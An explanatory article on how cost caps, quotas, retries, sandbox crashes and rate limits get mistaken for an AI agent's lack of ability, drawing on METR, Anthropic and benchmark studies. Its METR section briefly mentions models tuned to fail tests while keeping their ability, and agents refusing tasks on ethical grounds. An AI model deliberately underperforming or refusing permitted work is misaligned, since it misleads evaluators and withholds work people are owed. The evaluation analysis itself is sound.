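# Operational failures in agentic evaluations: how cost caps, quotas and retry policies can be mistaken for a model's lack of ability

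## How an agent evaluation runs, and where a run can stop

An agentic evaluation tests an AI agent on a task that takes many steps, such as repairing a program or booking a flight. The agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and that chooses its next step after each result. When the agent stops, a program checks its output and records a score. Sometimes the agent stops for a reason unrelated to the task, such as a dropped network connection or a lack of money in the account that pays for the model. The output is then blank or unfinished, and many scoring programs record it as a wrong answer.

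A run can score zero because of either an operational failure or a capability failure. In an operational failure, the run ends without a valid attempt because of something outside both the agent and the stated test conditions. In a capability failure, the agent had the stated conditions and still did not solve the task.

### The parts of an evaluation

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. A scaffold, made up of prompts, tools and a control loop, turns it into an agent. The loop carries out the tool calls the model requests and sends back the results. The model usually runs on its provider's computers, and the scaffold reaches it over the internet through an API, a service that accepts requests and charges for them by the token (a word or fragment of a word). The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a virtual machine or Docker container,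 where mistakes cannot damage anything else.

The harness is the software around all of this. It starts runs, enforces limits, collects outputs and passes them to the scorer, which is usually a set of automatic tests but sometimes a second language model or a person. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from first prompt to scored output. Papers also call a run a "rollout" or "trajectory". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls it a "trial", and calls the scaffold the "agent harness" and the harness the "evaluation harness". The guide also notes that testing an agent always tests the model and scaffold together, so a low score can come from either.

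*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes each task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, as a timed exam. Each task has an instruction, an environment with software and files already in place, a known-correct solution, tests that run after the agent stops, and an allowance of processor power, memory and time. The allowance is one of the task's stated conditions, so an agent that needs more has reached a limit of the task itself. If the sandbox never starts, the agent has not attempted the task.

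*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a harness that shows how these parts connect. The harness creates a separate environment for each task, copies in the files, logs every model call, enforces time limits, compares the agent's output with the expected answer and adds up the results. The scaffold has to supply only one function, which takes a task and returns a submission. This simple interface lets one harness test many different agents, but it also means that if the scaffold hides an error, the submission won't show it.

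### One coding run from prompt to score

SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, draws its tasks from real problem reports on the software-hosting site GitHub. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the agent receives the text of the report and the codebase as it stood before the fix. It has to return a patch, which lists the lines to add and remove. One set of tests then checks that the fault is gone, and another checks that whatever worked before still works.

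The harness first creates the sandbox and installs the scaffold. A run can end during this setup, before the model receives any input. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of terminal tasks, lists terminal sessions that did not open, containers that took too long to start, and agent software that would not install in the environment provided. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) includes a run that ended in six seconds because the sandbox service refused it because of a processor quota.

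The agent loop then begins. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* traces a short session in which a user asks the agent to fix failing tests. In the first of four calls, the model requests the test command, and the scaffold runs it and returns three failures. In the second, the model requests two files to read. In the third, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which now pass. In the fourth, it replies in plain text with no tool call, which ends the loop.

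Benchmark runs are much longer. The software firm nilenso examined 1,460 runs by two 2025 models on SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. Its *Reference Tables* list a median of 53 steps per run for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 78 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The agent can end the loop itself, by submitting its work or by giving up. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* has an example of each. One agent stopped on its own after ten turns and just under four minutes. Another said it was finished after 18 turns and 272,000 tokens, but its solution failed the tests. Neither run's record shows a failure outside the agent.

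A run can end when it reaches a declared limit on money, tokens, steps or time, which evaluators set partly because an agent can get stuck and keep running without making progress. A run that such a limit stops before the agent has finished is a budget-limited run, and the cap-hit rate is the share of runs that a given limit stopped. In Anthropic's example, a cap of two turns would have stopped the session after the agent had read the right files but just before it made the edit. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), treats reaching a limit as an early exit, not an error. The scorer still grades whatever output exists, and UK AISI's *Setting Limits* warns that the grade is "nearly always" incorrect.

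The provider can refuse a request because it exceeds a rate limit or a quota, or because the access key is invalid. A rate limit caps requests or tokens over a short period, and it clears with waiting. A quota caps total use or spending over a longer period, and it clears only when it resets or someone raises it. The connection can also drop, so that a request or its reply never arrives. Anthropic's software normally ends a session with a result message that contains either the final answer or a code for the limit that stopped it. After a connection or process failure, there is no result message.

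The sandbox can also fail during a run, sometimes because of the agent's own actions. In *InfraBench* (2026), whose tasks have agents operate and repair computer infrastructure, an agent can break a network route or disable an interface in its own environment. It can also damage the environment so badly that the scorer cannot run.

Many errors inside the loop don't end the run. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes a small coding scaffold that adds an error message to the conversation and continues if a command takes too long or the model's reply is in the wrong format. The run ends when the agent submits or reaches the cost or step limit. "Timeout" in a log can therefore mean that the agent recovered from a single slow command or that the whole run ended.

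The last stage is scoring, which can fail even when the agent has done everything right. The harness applies the agent's patch to the codebase and runs the tests in a fresh container, but the container may not start or the tests may hang. When scoring crashes, *SWE-Residual* (2026), a study of coding agents that start from another agent's unfinished work, reruns the scorer on the agent's final state and never records a scorer error as a task failure. The rerun is possible only because the harness saved that state.

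### Why the endings look alike afterwards

According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, a submission has three fields: the task's identifier, the model's name and the text of the patch. None of them records why the agent stopped. An agent that gave up after studying the code for an hour can submit an empty patch, and so can one whose account ran out of credit on its second request. If the patch is empty, the scorer runs no tests and the task does not count as solved.

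Unfinished patches are harder to spot. If a repair needs changes in two files and the connection drops after the first, the half-made patch may still apply cleanly and then fail some of the tests. The evaluation records a wrong repair, just as it would if the agent had misunderstood the fault. Kapoor and colleagues report that scorers also mark rate-limit errors as incorrect answers when a scaffold fails to pass the errors on.

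SWE-bench's scorer checks for some of these cases. Its summary has one line for likely infrastructure failures, such as a browser that never started, and another for failures that either the environment or the patch could have caused. Both lines are informational and don't change the total, because the same tasks are still counted as unsolved or as errors.

A single score can combine runs that ended in many different ways, as the SWE-Bench Pro runs show. GPT-5 solved 265 of 730 tasks, or 36.3%. In 438 runs, it submitted a patch with no recorded error. In another 185, there was a patch, but the harness had also logged an error such as a timeout or a full context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The remaining 107 runs ended with no submission: 53 on an unspecified error, 24 on a command timeout, 13 on the total running time limit, and most of the rest on a full context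 window or badly formatted replies.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to submit in only 12 runs, and it solved 319 tasks. The difference in missing submissions, 95 runs, is larger than the difference in solved tasks, 54. This doesn't show that GPT-5 was equally able, because an agent can fill its own context window or write malformed commands, and those endings may well reflect ability. Readers can't tell from the two percentages alone how much of the gap came from such faults and how much from the evaluation setup. To separate them, readers need each run's termination reason, the recorded cause of its end, reported separately from its score.

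### Why this matters more for agents

A single-answer test sends one question and receives one reply. If the request fails, the failure is easy to see and the request costs little to repeat. An agent's run depends on every step in a long sequence. Kapoor and colleagues carried out 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks, using more than 2.5 billion tokens at a total cost of about $40,000, or roughly 115,000 tokens and just under $2 per run. Some runs last for hours. In *SWE-Residual*, the agents that produced the unfinished work had up to eight hours each.

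Small failure rates add up over such a chain. If each call fails permanently with probability p, independently of the others, a run of n calls finishes with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.001, a figure chosen only for illustration, a single-answer test loses 0.1% of its answers. A run of 78 calls finishes about 92.5% of the time, so roughly one run in thirteen stops early. Real failures are not independent, since a provider outage can interrupt hundreds of parallel runs in the same minute. The failures may then mostly affect whichever model the evaluators were testing that day.

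Buchanan and colleagues found a much higher rate in practice. For an analysis of how Terminal-Bench runs end, they kept only runs that passed, finished with a wrong answer or ran out of time. They excluded roughly 27% of the runs they began with because those had ended in runner failures, provider interruptions, authentication errors, sandbox crashes or setup timeouts. The share will differ between harnesses, but one this large can obscure the difference between two neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

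Recovery is also harder, because by the fiftieth step the agent has changed files in the sandbox and built up a long conversation, and both may be lost with the run. A retry sends one failed request again, a restart begins the whole run again, and resumption continues the run from its saved state. The choice affects the score, because a restarted agent gets a fresh attempt that an uninterrupted agent never had. Careful evaluators therefore adopt a bounded resumption policy before they see the results. The policy specifies which interruptions they may retry, restart or resume, how often, and with what remaining budget. A run is unresolved if it still has no valid attempt after the permitted retries.

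### The headline score

Most leaderboards reduce all this to the number of solved tasks divided by the number of counted tasks, which SWE-bench publishes as "% Resolved". When each task has several runs, the fraction counts runs instead of tasks.

An evaluator who assumes that a run that hit its time limit must have failed, and scores it zero without testing the work, may undercount successes. Buchanan and colleagues tested the work that timed-out agents had left behind, and 11.8% of those runs passed because the agents had completed the task but had not stopped.

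The denominator of a pass rate depends on which runs count. *TerminalWorld* gives two figures for the same runs: passes divided by all tasks, and passes divided by all tasks minus errors. In that paper, an error means that the harness failed before the agent could make an attempt, while a run that reaches its time limit counts as an ordinary failure. Suppose an agent is given 100 tasks, solves 50 and fails 40, and the sandboxes for the other ten never start. The first figure is 50% and the second 55.6%. If those ten runs had actually timed out but were recorded as sandbox errors, the second figure would still be 55.6% when it should be 50%. For this reason, some evaluators also publish coverage, the number of scored runs divided by the number planned. In one set of experiments in *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, coverage was 2,062 out of 2,073, so the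 missing runs could have added at most 11 successes.

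## What separates an operational failure from a lack of ability

Before evaluators decide whether to count a stopped run, they need to know whether the stop is evidence about the agent's ability. It helps to ask whether the same agent would have solved the task without the interruption. This counterfactual test removes only the interruption and leaves the model, scaffold, task and stated conditions unchanged.

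### Applying the counterfactual test

Suppose an agent is forty steps into repairing a program when its network connection drops. This is an operational failure, because the agent would otherwise have continued under the benchmark's specified conditions.

Suppose instead that the agent stops at the same step because it has spent its declared allowance of $2. Evaluators could remove that stop only by giving the agent more money than the rules allow, which would make it a different test. This budget-limited run shows that the agent did not solve the task for $2, but not what it would have done with $4. If the agent submits a wrong patch while it still has money left, nothing interrupted it, and the run is a capability failure.

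A run that ends in an operational failure might have failed anyway. For example, the agent may have been rewriting the wrong file when the connection dropped. Whether a failure counts as operational depends on what stopped the run, which evaluators can often find in a log. To judge how much the stop distorted the score, they have to estimate whether the run would otherwise have passed.

An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on another, so any estimate of whether an interrupted run would have passed is a probability. If interruptions stop a share q of all runs, and those runs would have passed with probability r, counting them as failures lowers the score by q × r. With 5% of runs interrupted, the score drops by 3 percentage points if r is 60% and by half a point if r is 10%.

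The direct way to estimate r is to run the agent again without the obstacle. Buchanan and colleagues did this for the time limits in Terminal-Bench 2.1, their repaired version of the command-line benchmark. At the standard limits, more than half of all failed runs had timed out. The share ranged from 18% under Google's Gemini CLI scaffold to 68% under Anthropic's Claude Code. They then gave some agents up to 32 times as long.

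At the standard time limits, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's common scaffold. Extra time closed most of that gap, so in many of the runs that had timed out, the agent was able to do the task but too slow to finish. At the longest limit, few runs timed out except with some small models, so most of the remaining failures had a cause other than time.

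A declared limit can itself be faulty. Buchanan and colleagues required each task's limits to be at least 1.5 times what its known-correct solution and tests had been observed to need. Of the 28 tasks the team repaired, eight had environment problems, such as memory limits that were too tight. If even the known-correct solution cannot finish reliably, a score of zero provides no information about the agent, even if the benchmark declared the limit in advance.

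The AI company Z.ai had corrected the environments of Terminal-Bench 2.0 so that Claude Code could run in them. One correction added a system utility whose absence had crashed the agent. By Z.ai's own figures, which Buchanan and colleagues cite, the environment corrections alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

The fault can also occur after the agent has finished. Some interactive benchmarks start grading only when the agent takes a specific action, such as calling a tool that closes the session. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) points out that a scaffold that ends sessions another way may never trigger the grader, and that evaluation software usually records the missing grade as a failure.

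### How METR divides failures

METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, classifies failures differently in its guidelines on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. METR calls a failure "spurious" if it is unrelated to underlying capability and could be removed by a bug fix, a little training or some work on the scaffold, provided the same fix would work on almost any other set of tasks. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. A middle category, "tradeoffs", covers problems that are easy to fix on one kind of task but whose fix may cause trouble on another.

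METR counts every bug as spurious. Its examples include operational failures such as crashed runs, incorrectly set token or time limits, and a queue for the model that stalls the agent until something it was working with has expired.

METR's spurious category also includes many failures that come from the agent itself, such as refusing a task on ethical grounds, giving up with most of its budget left, or failing to follow a simple format. The counterfactual test counts these as the agent's failures because nothing outside the agent interrupted it. METR excuses them because it wants to know what the model could do after a moderate amount of further work. Someone who steals a model can retrain it, and users of a public model will try many prompts. Evaluators may also worry that someone has adjusted the model to fail the test tasks while keeping most of its underlying ability.

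Running out of budget can fall into any of METR's categories, depending on the reason:

- If the evaluators set the wrong limit, the failure is a bug and therefore spurious.
- If the agent chose a strategy that it could have known would not fit the budget, the failure is also spurious.
- If the agent checked each step so carefully that it ran out of tokens, METR calls it a tradeoff.
- If the agent misjudges what its approaches will cost, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, METR calls it real.

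The direction of the errors matters because METR expects a spurious habit to recur and to cause errors mostly in the same direction. An attentive person with no knowledge of the subject should be able to spot such a habit.

When a spurious failure occurs during the final test, METR lets evaluators fix the cause and rerun the task, patch over the problem and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. Counting it as a success assumes that r is 100%. That may be reasonable when the agent had finished the work and a formatting rule rejected it, but it is far too generous when a connection drops halfway through a hard task. For real failures, evaluators try to improve the agent on a separate set of practice tasks, then accept whatever failures remain in the final test. They may treat tradeoffs as either spurious or real failures.

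When METR published the guidelines, it had not tried the full procedure or confirmed by experiment that the categories behave as it expected. It describes its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

### Ability under good conditions or the system as deployed

The counterfactual test depends on the stated conditions, which depend on what the evaluators want to know. A researcher testing whether a model can find a flaw in a program will want a working network and a responsive provider. A company that plans to let an agent issue refunds overnight also needs to know what happens when the payment service stops responding.

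Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the second kind of performance separately. They first run all tasks under normal conditions to get a baseline accuracy, Acc₀. They then run them again while deliberately causing faults such as tool timeouts and error responses, which gives Acc_fault. Fault robustness is the ratio of the two, capped at 1:

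R_fault = min(Acc_fault / Acc₀, 1)

A hypothetical agent that solves 60% of tasks normally and 45% under faults has a fault robustness of 0.75. One that solves 40% in both conditions scores 1, although it is less capable. In this design the faults are part of the stated conditions, so an agent that gives up after a single timeout has failed at something the evaluators meant to test. An accidental timeout during an ordinary benchmark run is different because it may affect one model but not another.

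Published benchmarks classify budget-limited runs differently. *KISS* (2026), which tests agents on Earth-science simulations, attributes the outcome to infrastructure if the agent was still working when it reached the 60-minute limit. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026), on agents that set up engineering simulations, attributes running out of turns to the agent's competence, even though it describes the case as "solvable in principle". If both papers gave budget-limited runs a separate label, readers could compare their results without first reclassifying those runs.

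Runs that a provider stops on safety grounds are harder to classify. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 32 scientific programs to speed up. An agent's score is the average share of running time it saves, and an incorrect program counts as zero. During three of Claude Opus 5.5's runs, the provider's safety classifiers flagged cybersecurity or biology content and stopped the agent. The researchers counted all three as failures, which gave the model a score of 59.4%. It scored 65.6% on the other 29 tasks.

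Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the benchmark with 67.4% on all 32 tasks. Much of its eight-point lead over Opus may come from the classifiers, but the comparison is rough because the 29 tasks leave out three that Sonnet attempted. Each model also had only one scored run per task, and the scores from repeated runs of two other agents had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points.

For a customer who wants faster code, 59.4% is the relevant figure, because the same classifiers will apply to the customer's requests. An evaluator interested in what someone could do with stolen model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) needs to repeat those three tasks with the classifiers off, since the thief would not face them and the evaluator has no valid attempt on any of the three.

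Evaluators can serve both kinds of reader by publishing two sets of results. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents on electrical engineering, reports results with and without the retries that followed infrastructure failures.

### Anthropic's experiment with resource limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports how an agent's score changed as engineers varied the resources available to it. While running Terminal-Bench 2.0 on the company's own cluster, the engineers had noticed that their scores did not match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

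The cause was how the cluster enforced each task's resource allowance. A container has a guaranteed allocation, which the system reserves in advance, and a hard limit, at which the system kills it. Anthropic's cluster set both to the figure in the task's specification, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's sandbox provider let containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

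The engineers then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the specification (1x) to no cap at all. They kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same. Three of the settings show the pattern:

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | no significant change (p = 0.40) |
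| Uncapped | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

The error rate fell by 3.7 points between the 1x and 3x settings. If the settings made no difference, a change at least that large would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time (p < 0.001). The score, however, changed no more than chance could explain. Anthropic concludes that most of the runs that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway, because the agents hit the memory limit while exploring and were not on the way to a correct solution.

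The p-value alone cannot establish this. Scores across the moderate settings differed by just under 2 points, and a rise of that size would also be consistent with about half of the rescued runs passing. The conclusion rests mainly on what the engineers saw in their data. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that every interrupted run would otherwise have succeeded.

Between 3x and uncapped, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4 points. Even if every run that no longer crashed had passed, that would explain only 1.6 points of the gain, so the rest must have come from runs that had not been crashing. With more memory, agents could install large packages, start expensive processes and run demanding test suites. Success rates rose markedly on tasks such as compile-compcert, in which the agent builds a compiler.

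Raising the limits up to about 3x mostly made the evaluation more stable, while raising them further made the tasks easier. Tight limits favour agents that write lean code, and generous limits favour agents that make good use of resource-intensive tools. Removing every limit to avoid interruptions therefore changes what the evaluation tests.

Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, as one would expect, because its tasks need fewer resources. When Anthropic varied the available memory on 227 problems, with ten runs per problem, the score rose steadily to 1.54 points above the baseline at five times the memory. The main result had the same direction for other Claude models, though its size varied. Anthropic had not rigorously tested models from other companies.

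Anthropic recommends specifying the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit separately, and setting them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard limit of three times the specification met that standard. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their settings.

### Heavy packages, rate limits and loops

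One Terminal-Bench task, bn-fit-modify, asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Anthropic reports that some models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data science. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has started writing its solution. This looks like an infrastructure crash in a log, but other models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

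If the benchmark declared the memory limit and enforced it as declared, the crash resulted from the agent's choice, and the run is a capability failure under those conditions, though it does not show that the model cannot fit a Bayesian network. If the cluster killed the container over a brief spike that the benchmark meant to tolerate, the run is an operational failure. The same log line is consistent with both cases, so evaluators also need to know how the cluster enforced the limit.

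Liu and colleagues count running out of memory as the agent's failure. This rule is easy to defend because each agent has eight hours to build and test its program repeatedly before submitting it. *InfraBench* also holds agents responsible for damaging their own environment. Its scorer still runs if it can and counts every resulting failed check against the agent, so an agent cannot get a new attempt by breaking its sandbox. A failure during setup, however, is not scored and leads to a new attempt.

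Rate limits raise a similar problem, because the limit may be part of the system under attack. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) requires an agent to break into AI systems and recover a hidden string called a flag. The agent has up to 100 steps for each of the 70 challenges, and the challenge server limits how often the agent may query it. The researchers call this limit a "core environmental constraint", since a human attacker would also have to plan around it.

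In AIRTBench, the target system imposes the rate limits, and the agent sees the resulting errors as part of the task. One flag submitted by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contained the words "IWillNeverAttemptThisChallengeAgainWithThisRateLimit". An agent that floods the server with requests and gets blocked has made a mistake within the stated conditions. A rate limit at the model's provider is different because it would keep requests from reaching the model.

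The size of that handicap is unclear. Gemini 2.5 Pro hit rate limits in 38.1% of its runs and solved 34.3%, while Llama 3.3 70B hit them in 2.1% and solved none. Dawson and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models adapt well, but it may equally be that agents that make more progress send more requests and so hit more limits. We can't tell from these figures which explanation is right, because every model faced the limits. The figures do suggest that rate limits don't explain Llama's failures.

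When an agent loops until its budget is gone, the run is budget-limited, but a larger budget would probably have led only to more repetitions. *AgenticDataBench* (2026) tested this on data-analysis tasks and found that higher limits on steps and total time only prolonged unproductive loops. Fewer than 0.6% of tasks had exceeded the original limits, though, so raising them could have helped little. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of whether agents will carry out harmful tasks split into smaller steps, counts reaching the step limit after loops or repeated errors as a capability failure.

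METR might count some of these loops as spurious failures. It includes repetitive behaviour in that category because a small change to the prompt or scaffold may be enough to stop it. But it treats persisting too long with an unpromising strategy as a tradeoff.

A long run may be slow progress rather than a loop. The longer time limits in Terminal-Bench 2.1 turned some timeouts into successes. In AIRTBench, solved runs used 8,600 tokens on average and unsolved runs 49,200, but the harness made each agent continue until it found the flag or reached the step limit. Failed runs were therefore long by design, and the difference does not show that agents succeed early or not at all. Evaluators have to read the log to tell a loop from slow progress.

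### What each mistake costs

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 20 of the 40 tasks in a test for dangerous capabilities. One model would solve 22 under the stated conditions, but an outage stops four of its runs, three of which would have passed. The evaluators count all four as failures, so the model scores 19 and the developer releases it without the safeguards.

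Suppose a weaker model solves 18 tasks, but the evaluators mistake five of its real failures for infrastructure errors and exclude them. The score becomes 18 out of 35, or 51.4%, and the developer adds safeguards that its own rule did not require. METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that evaluators can underestimate a model if they misclassify some of its failures, and overestimate it if they wrongly treat failures as spurious.

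When a company is choosing between two coding agents, either mistake may lead it to buy the worse one. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the two mistakes have less equal consequences. One can lead to unneeded safeguards, which take time and money and may make the model less useful. The other can leave a dangerous ability open to misuse, and the developer may learn of it only after someone has used it.

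METR's elicitation guidelines are cautious for this reason. Evaluators may use their judgement about which runs to exclude or repeat, but not in a way that lowers the total score. If the score falls significantly after such changes, METR treats this as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation. Evaluators may dismiss a success, and alter and rerun the task, only if there is a clear bug or a new human attempt shows that the task is significantly easier than they had thought.

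This caution doesn't justify excusing every failure. If evaluators also repeat runs in which the agent had a fair chance, a model may appear to cross a danger threshold only because it had more attempts than an earlier model. That would make the threshold less useful as a warning.

Safety evaluations also have to support a stronger claim than most benchmarks do, because a developer who wants to release a model without safeguards needs evidence of what it cannot do, not just a record of what it achieved. METR evaluated OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview in 2024 and said it could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities, even though neither model outperformed the best public model METR had already tested.

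In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their safety evaluations. One of those assumptions is that the evaluators adequately drew out the model's capabilities. A developer can hardly justify that assumption without knowing how many of the model's zero scores came from interrupted runs.

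## Limits on spending, tokens, steps and time

When a run reaches a budget limit, it ends because of a rule the evaluators chose, such as "100 steps" or "$2 per task". Evaluations differ in what they count as a step, how they add up spending, and what the scorer receives when the limit stops the agent. The same agent can therefore get different scores from two evaluations with the same stated limit.

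### How a harness meters each limit

UK AISI's Inspect software supports six kinds of limit on a run:

| Limit | What counts towards it | When Inspect checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Clock time | Throughout the run |
| Working time | Clock time minus most waiting | Periodically, for example at a model call |
| Messages | Every message in the conversation | At each model call and whenever the conversation changes |
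| Tokens | All tokens, output tokens only, or a weighted mix | At each model call |
| Turns | Model replies | After each reply |
| Cost | Tokens multiplied by their prices | At each model call |

A time limit can cut the agent off in the middle of a command. One command that never finishes can also use up all the time, so UK AISI suggests a separate timeout for commands. Its example allows 15 minutes for the run and three minutes for each command, so five commands that hang would still use up the whole run.

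When the harness checks a limit at model calls, it stops the agent between actions. But it can measure a reply's length only after receiving it, so the last reply may take the run over its token or cost limit.

Under a message limit, an agent that calls more tools per turn gets fewer turns. Suppose the limit is 30 messages and the conversation opens with a system message and a user message. An agent that calls one tool per turn adds two messages each time, its own reply and the tool's result, and gets 14 turns. An agent that calls three tools per turn adds four messages each time and gets only seven turns, although it makes more tool calls in total.

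The choice of what to count matters even more for token limits. Each request sends the whole conversation again, and by default Inspect counts all of it every time. If an agent sends 20,000 tokens and receives 500 on each turn, a limit of 500,000 tokens allows 24 turns. If the limit counts only output, it allows 1,000 turns, and if it counts all output plus a tenth of the input, it allows 200. Output includes reasoning tokens, which the model generates while working out its reply. Kapoor and colleagues point out that providers count tokens in different ways, so the same token limit may allow two models different amounts of text.

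The word "step" has no fixed meaning either. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer through its mouse and keyboard. Each agent had 100 steps per task, but a step ended only when the agent used the mouse or keyboard, so it could run shell commands and read files without using up a step. In one task, the agent made 50 model calls in 17 steps. A limit of 40 model calls would have stopped it before it finished.

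Harnesses also differ in how they count failed model calls. Inspect counts a turn once, after any retries have succeeded. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (May, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a harness in which a failed call or a rejected reply still uses up one of the agent's turns. In one test condition, the agent averaged 13.2 attempted turns per run but only 9.8 logged steps, so about a quarter of the turns did no work.

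Inspect's cost limit for an agent does not count model calls made by a monitor that watches the agent or by a model that approves its tool use. Inspect still reports what those calls cost, so a run's total cost can exceed the limit even when the harness is working correctly.

### What the scorer receives at the limit

When a limit stops the agent, the harness may submit nothing, require a final answer, or submit the work as it stands, as Inspect does. Work submitted as it stands usually fails, but 11.8% of the timed-out Terminal-Bench runs passed. Kumar and colleagues found a similar share on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. They tested UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, on 361 tasks, and 147 of its runs reached the step cap. The scorer marked 15 of those 147 runs, or 10.2%, as correct.

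A coding study appears to show the effect of submitting nothing. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran two Qwen models on 150 SWE-bench tasks, eight times each, with a cap of 100 steps:

| Model | Runs | Runs at the cap | Empty patches | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1,200 | 8.2% (about 98) | 105 | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1,200 | 48.5% (about 582) | 603 | 34.0% |

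Both models had slightly more empty patches than capped runs. We would expect this if the scaffold submitted an empty patch whenever an agent reached the cap, and a few agents also submitted empty patches for other reasons. At least 21 of the smaller model's empty patches must have come from runs that ended before the cap.

Another result from the study fits this explanation. When the researchers restarted the larger model from many points within its failed runs, about 4,800 of the continuations used up their remaining steps, and none of those passed. A low pass rate is expected for continuations of failed runs, but some would probably have passed if the scorer had tested the files they left behind.

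If a tenth of the smaller model's capped runs contained a working fix, as on OSWorld, testing those files would raise its score from 34% to about 39%. This estimate is rough because desktop tasks differ from code repairs, but it suggests that the choice of what to submit can affect the score as much as many differences between models.

Evaluators can also have the scaffold detect when a run reaches its limit and make one last model call asking for an answer. This suits questions with short answers, but it leads to guessing. If 20 runs reach the limit on questions with four options, random guesses will get about five of them right. The other 15 or so will look like ordinary wrong answers unless the harness records that the limit forced them.

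A forced ending can also look like a decision by the agent. Kumar and colleagues report that UI-TARS declared its own failure in 142 runs, while their stronger agent never did. They conclude that the more capable agent had become less willing to report trouble. But UI-TARS claimed success in 214 of its 361 runs, and the remaining 147 equal the number of runs that reached the step cap. Nearly all of the declared failures must therefore have come from capped runs. The agent's software probably recorded a failure when the steps ran out. If so, the 142 declarations are weak evidence of the model's willingness to report trouble.

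Limits inside a scaffold can be even harder to notice. The stronger agent in the same study first checks whether each task is possible, and this check has its own limit of 20 turns. On 14 tasks the check ran out of turns, and the scaffold treated the task as possible and continued. None of these 14 cases appears as a capped run, because the run itself continued.

### What $2 buys

A dollar cap allows a different number of turns for each model. UK AISI's instructions for Inspect include an example price list, in dollars per million tokens:

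| Model | Input | Output | Writing input to the cache | Reading input from the cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 2.50 | 0.10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.01 |

Suppose again that an agent sends 20,000 tokens and receives 500 on every turn. With Sonnet, the input costs $0.04 and the output $0.005, so a turn costs $0.045 and $2 pays for 44 turns. With Luna, a turn costs $0.00225 and $2 pays for 888 turns. An evaluator who gives both models $2 therefore gives Luna twenty times as many turns as Sonnet.

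Kapoor and colleagues list an even wider range of prices from September 2025. A million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 but only $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. For a million output tokens, the prices were $75 and $0.40. At those prices, $2 would have paid for five turns with Opus and 909 with Flash.

The calculation also depends on caching, because most of each request repeats the previous one and providers charge less for text they have stored. If Sonnet's entire input were billed at the cache-read price, a turn would cost $0.007 and $2 would pay for 285 turns. Real runs fall between 44 and 285 turns because each turn adds some new text. If 19,000 of the 20,000 tokens are read from the cache and the other 1,000 are new and written to it, a turn costs $0.0094 and the agent gets 212 turns.

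A harness that ignored the cache would charge the agent $0.045 for each of those turns and stop it after 44, when the real bill was 41 cents. In the 50-call desktop task, the agent sent about 907,000 input tokens and received 7,287 output tokens. Slightly more than half of the input came from the cache, which reduced the cost from about $0.258 to $0.143. With a 20-cent cap, a harness that used full prices would have stopped this successful run even though the actual bill was below the cap.

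In most runs the conversation also grows, so each turn costs more than the last. Suppose the first request to Sonnet contains 1,000 tokens, each later request contains 1,000 more than the one before, every reply has 500 tokens, and there is no caching. The total cost of n turns is then

0.001n² + 0.006n dollars.

A $2 cap allows 41 turns and a $4 cap allows 60. Doubling the cap increases the number of turns by less than 50%, so a small improvement after doubling a dollar cap may partly reflect how few turns were added.

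Evaluators often combine limits, so the limit that stops a run may depend on the model. With caps of $2 and 300 turns, Sonnet in the first example reaches the spending cap at 44 turns, while Luna reaches the turn cap after spending about 68 cents. Although the rules are the same, Sonnet's score shows what it does with $2 and Luna's shows what it does with 300 turns.

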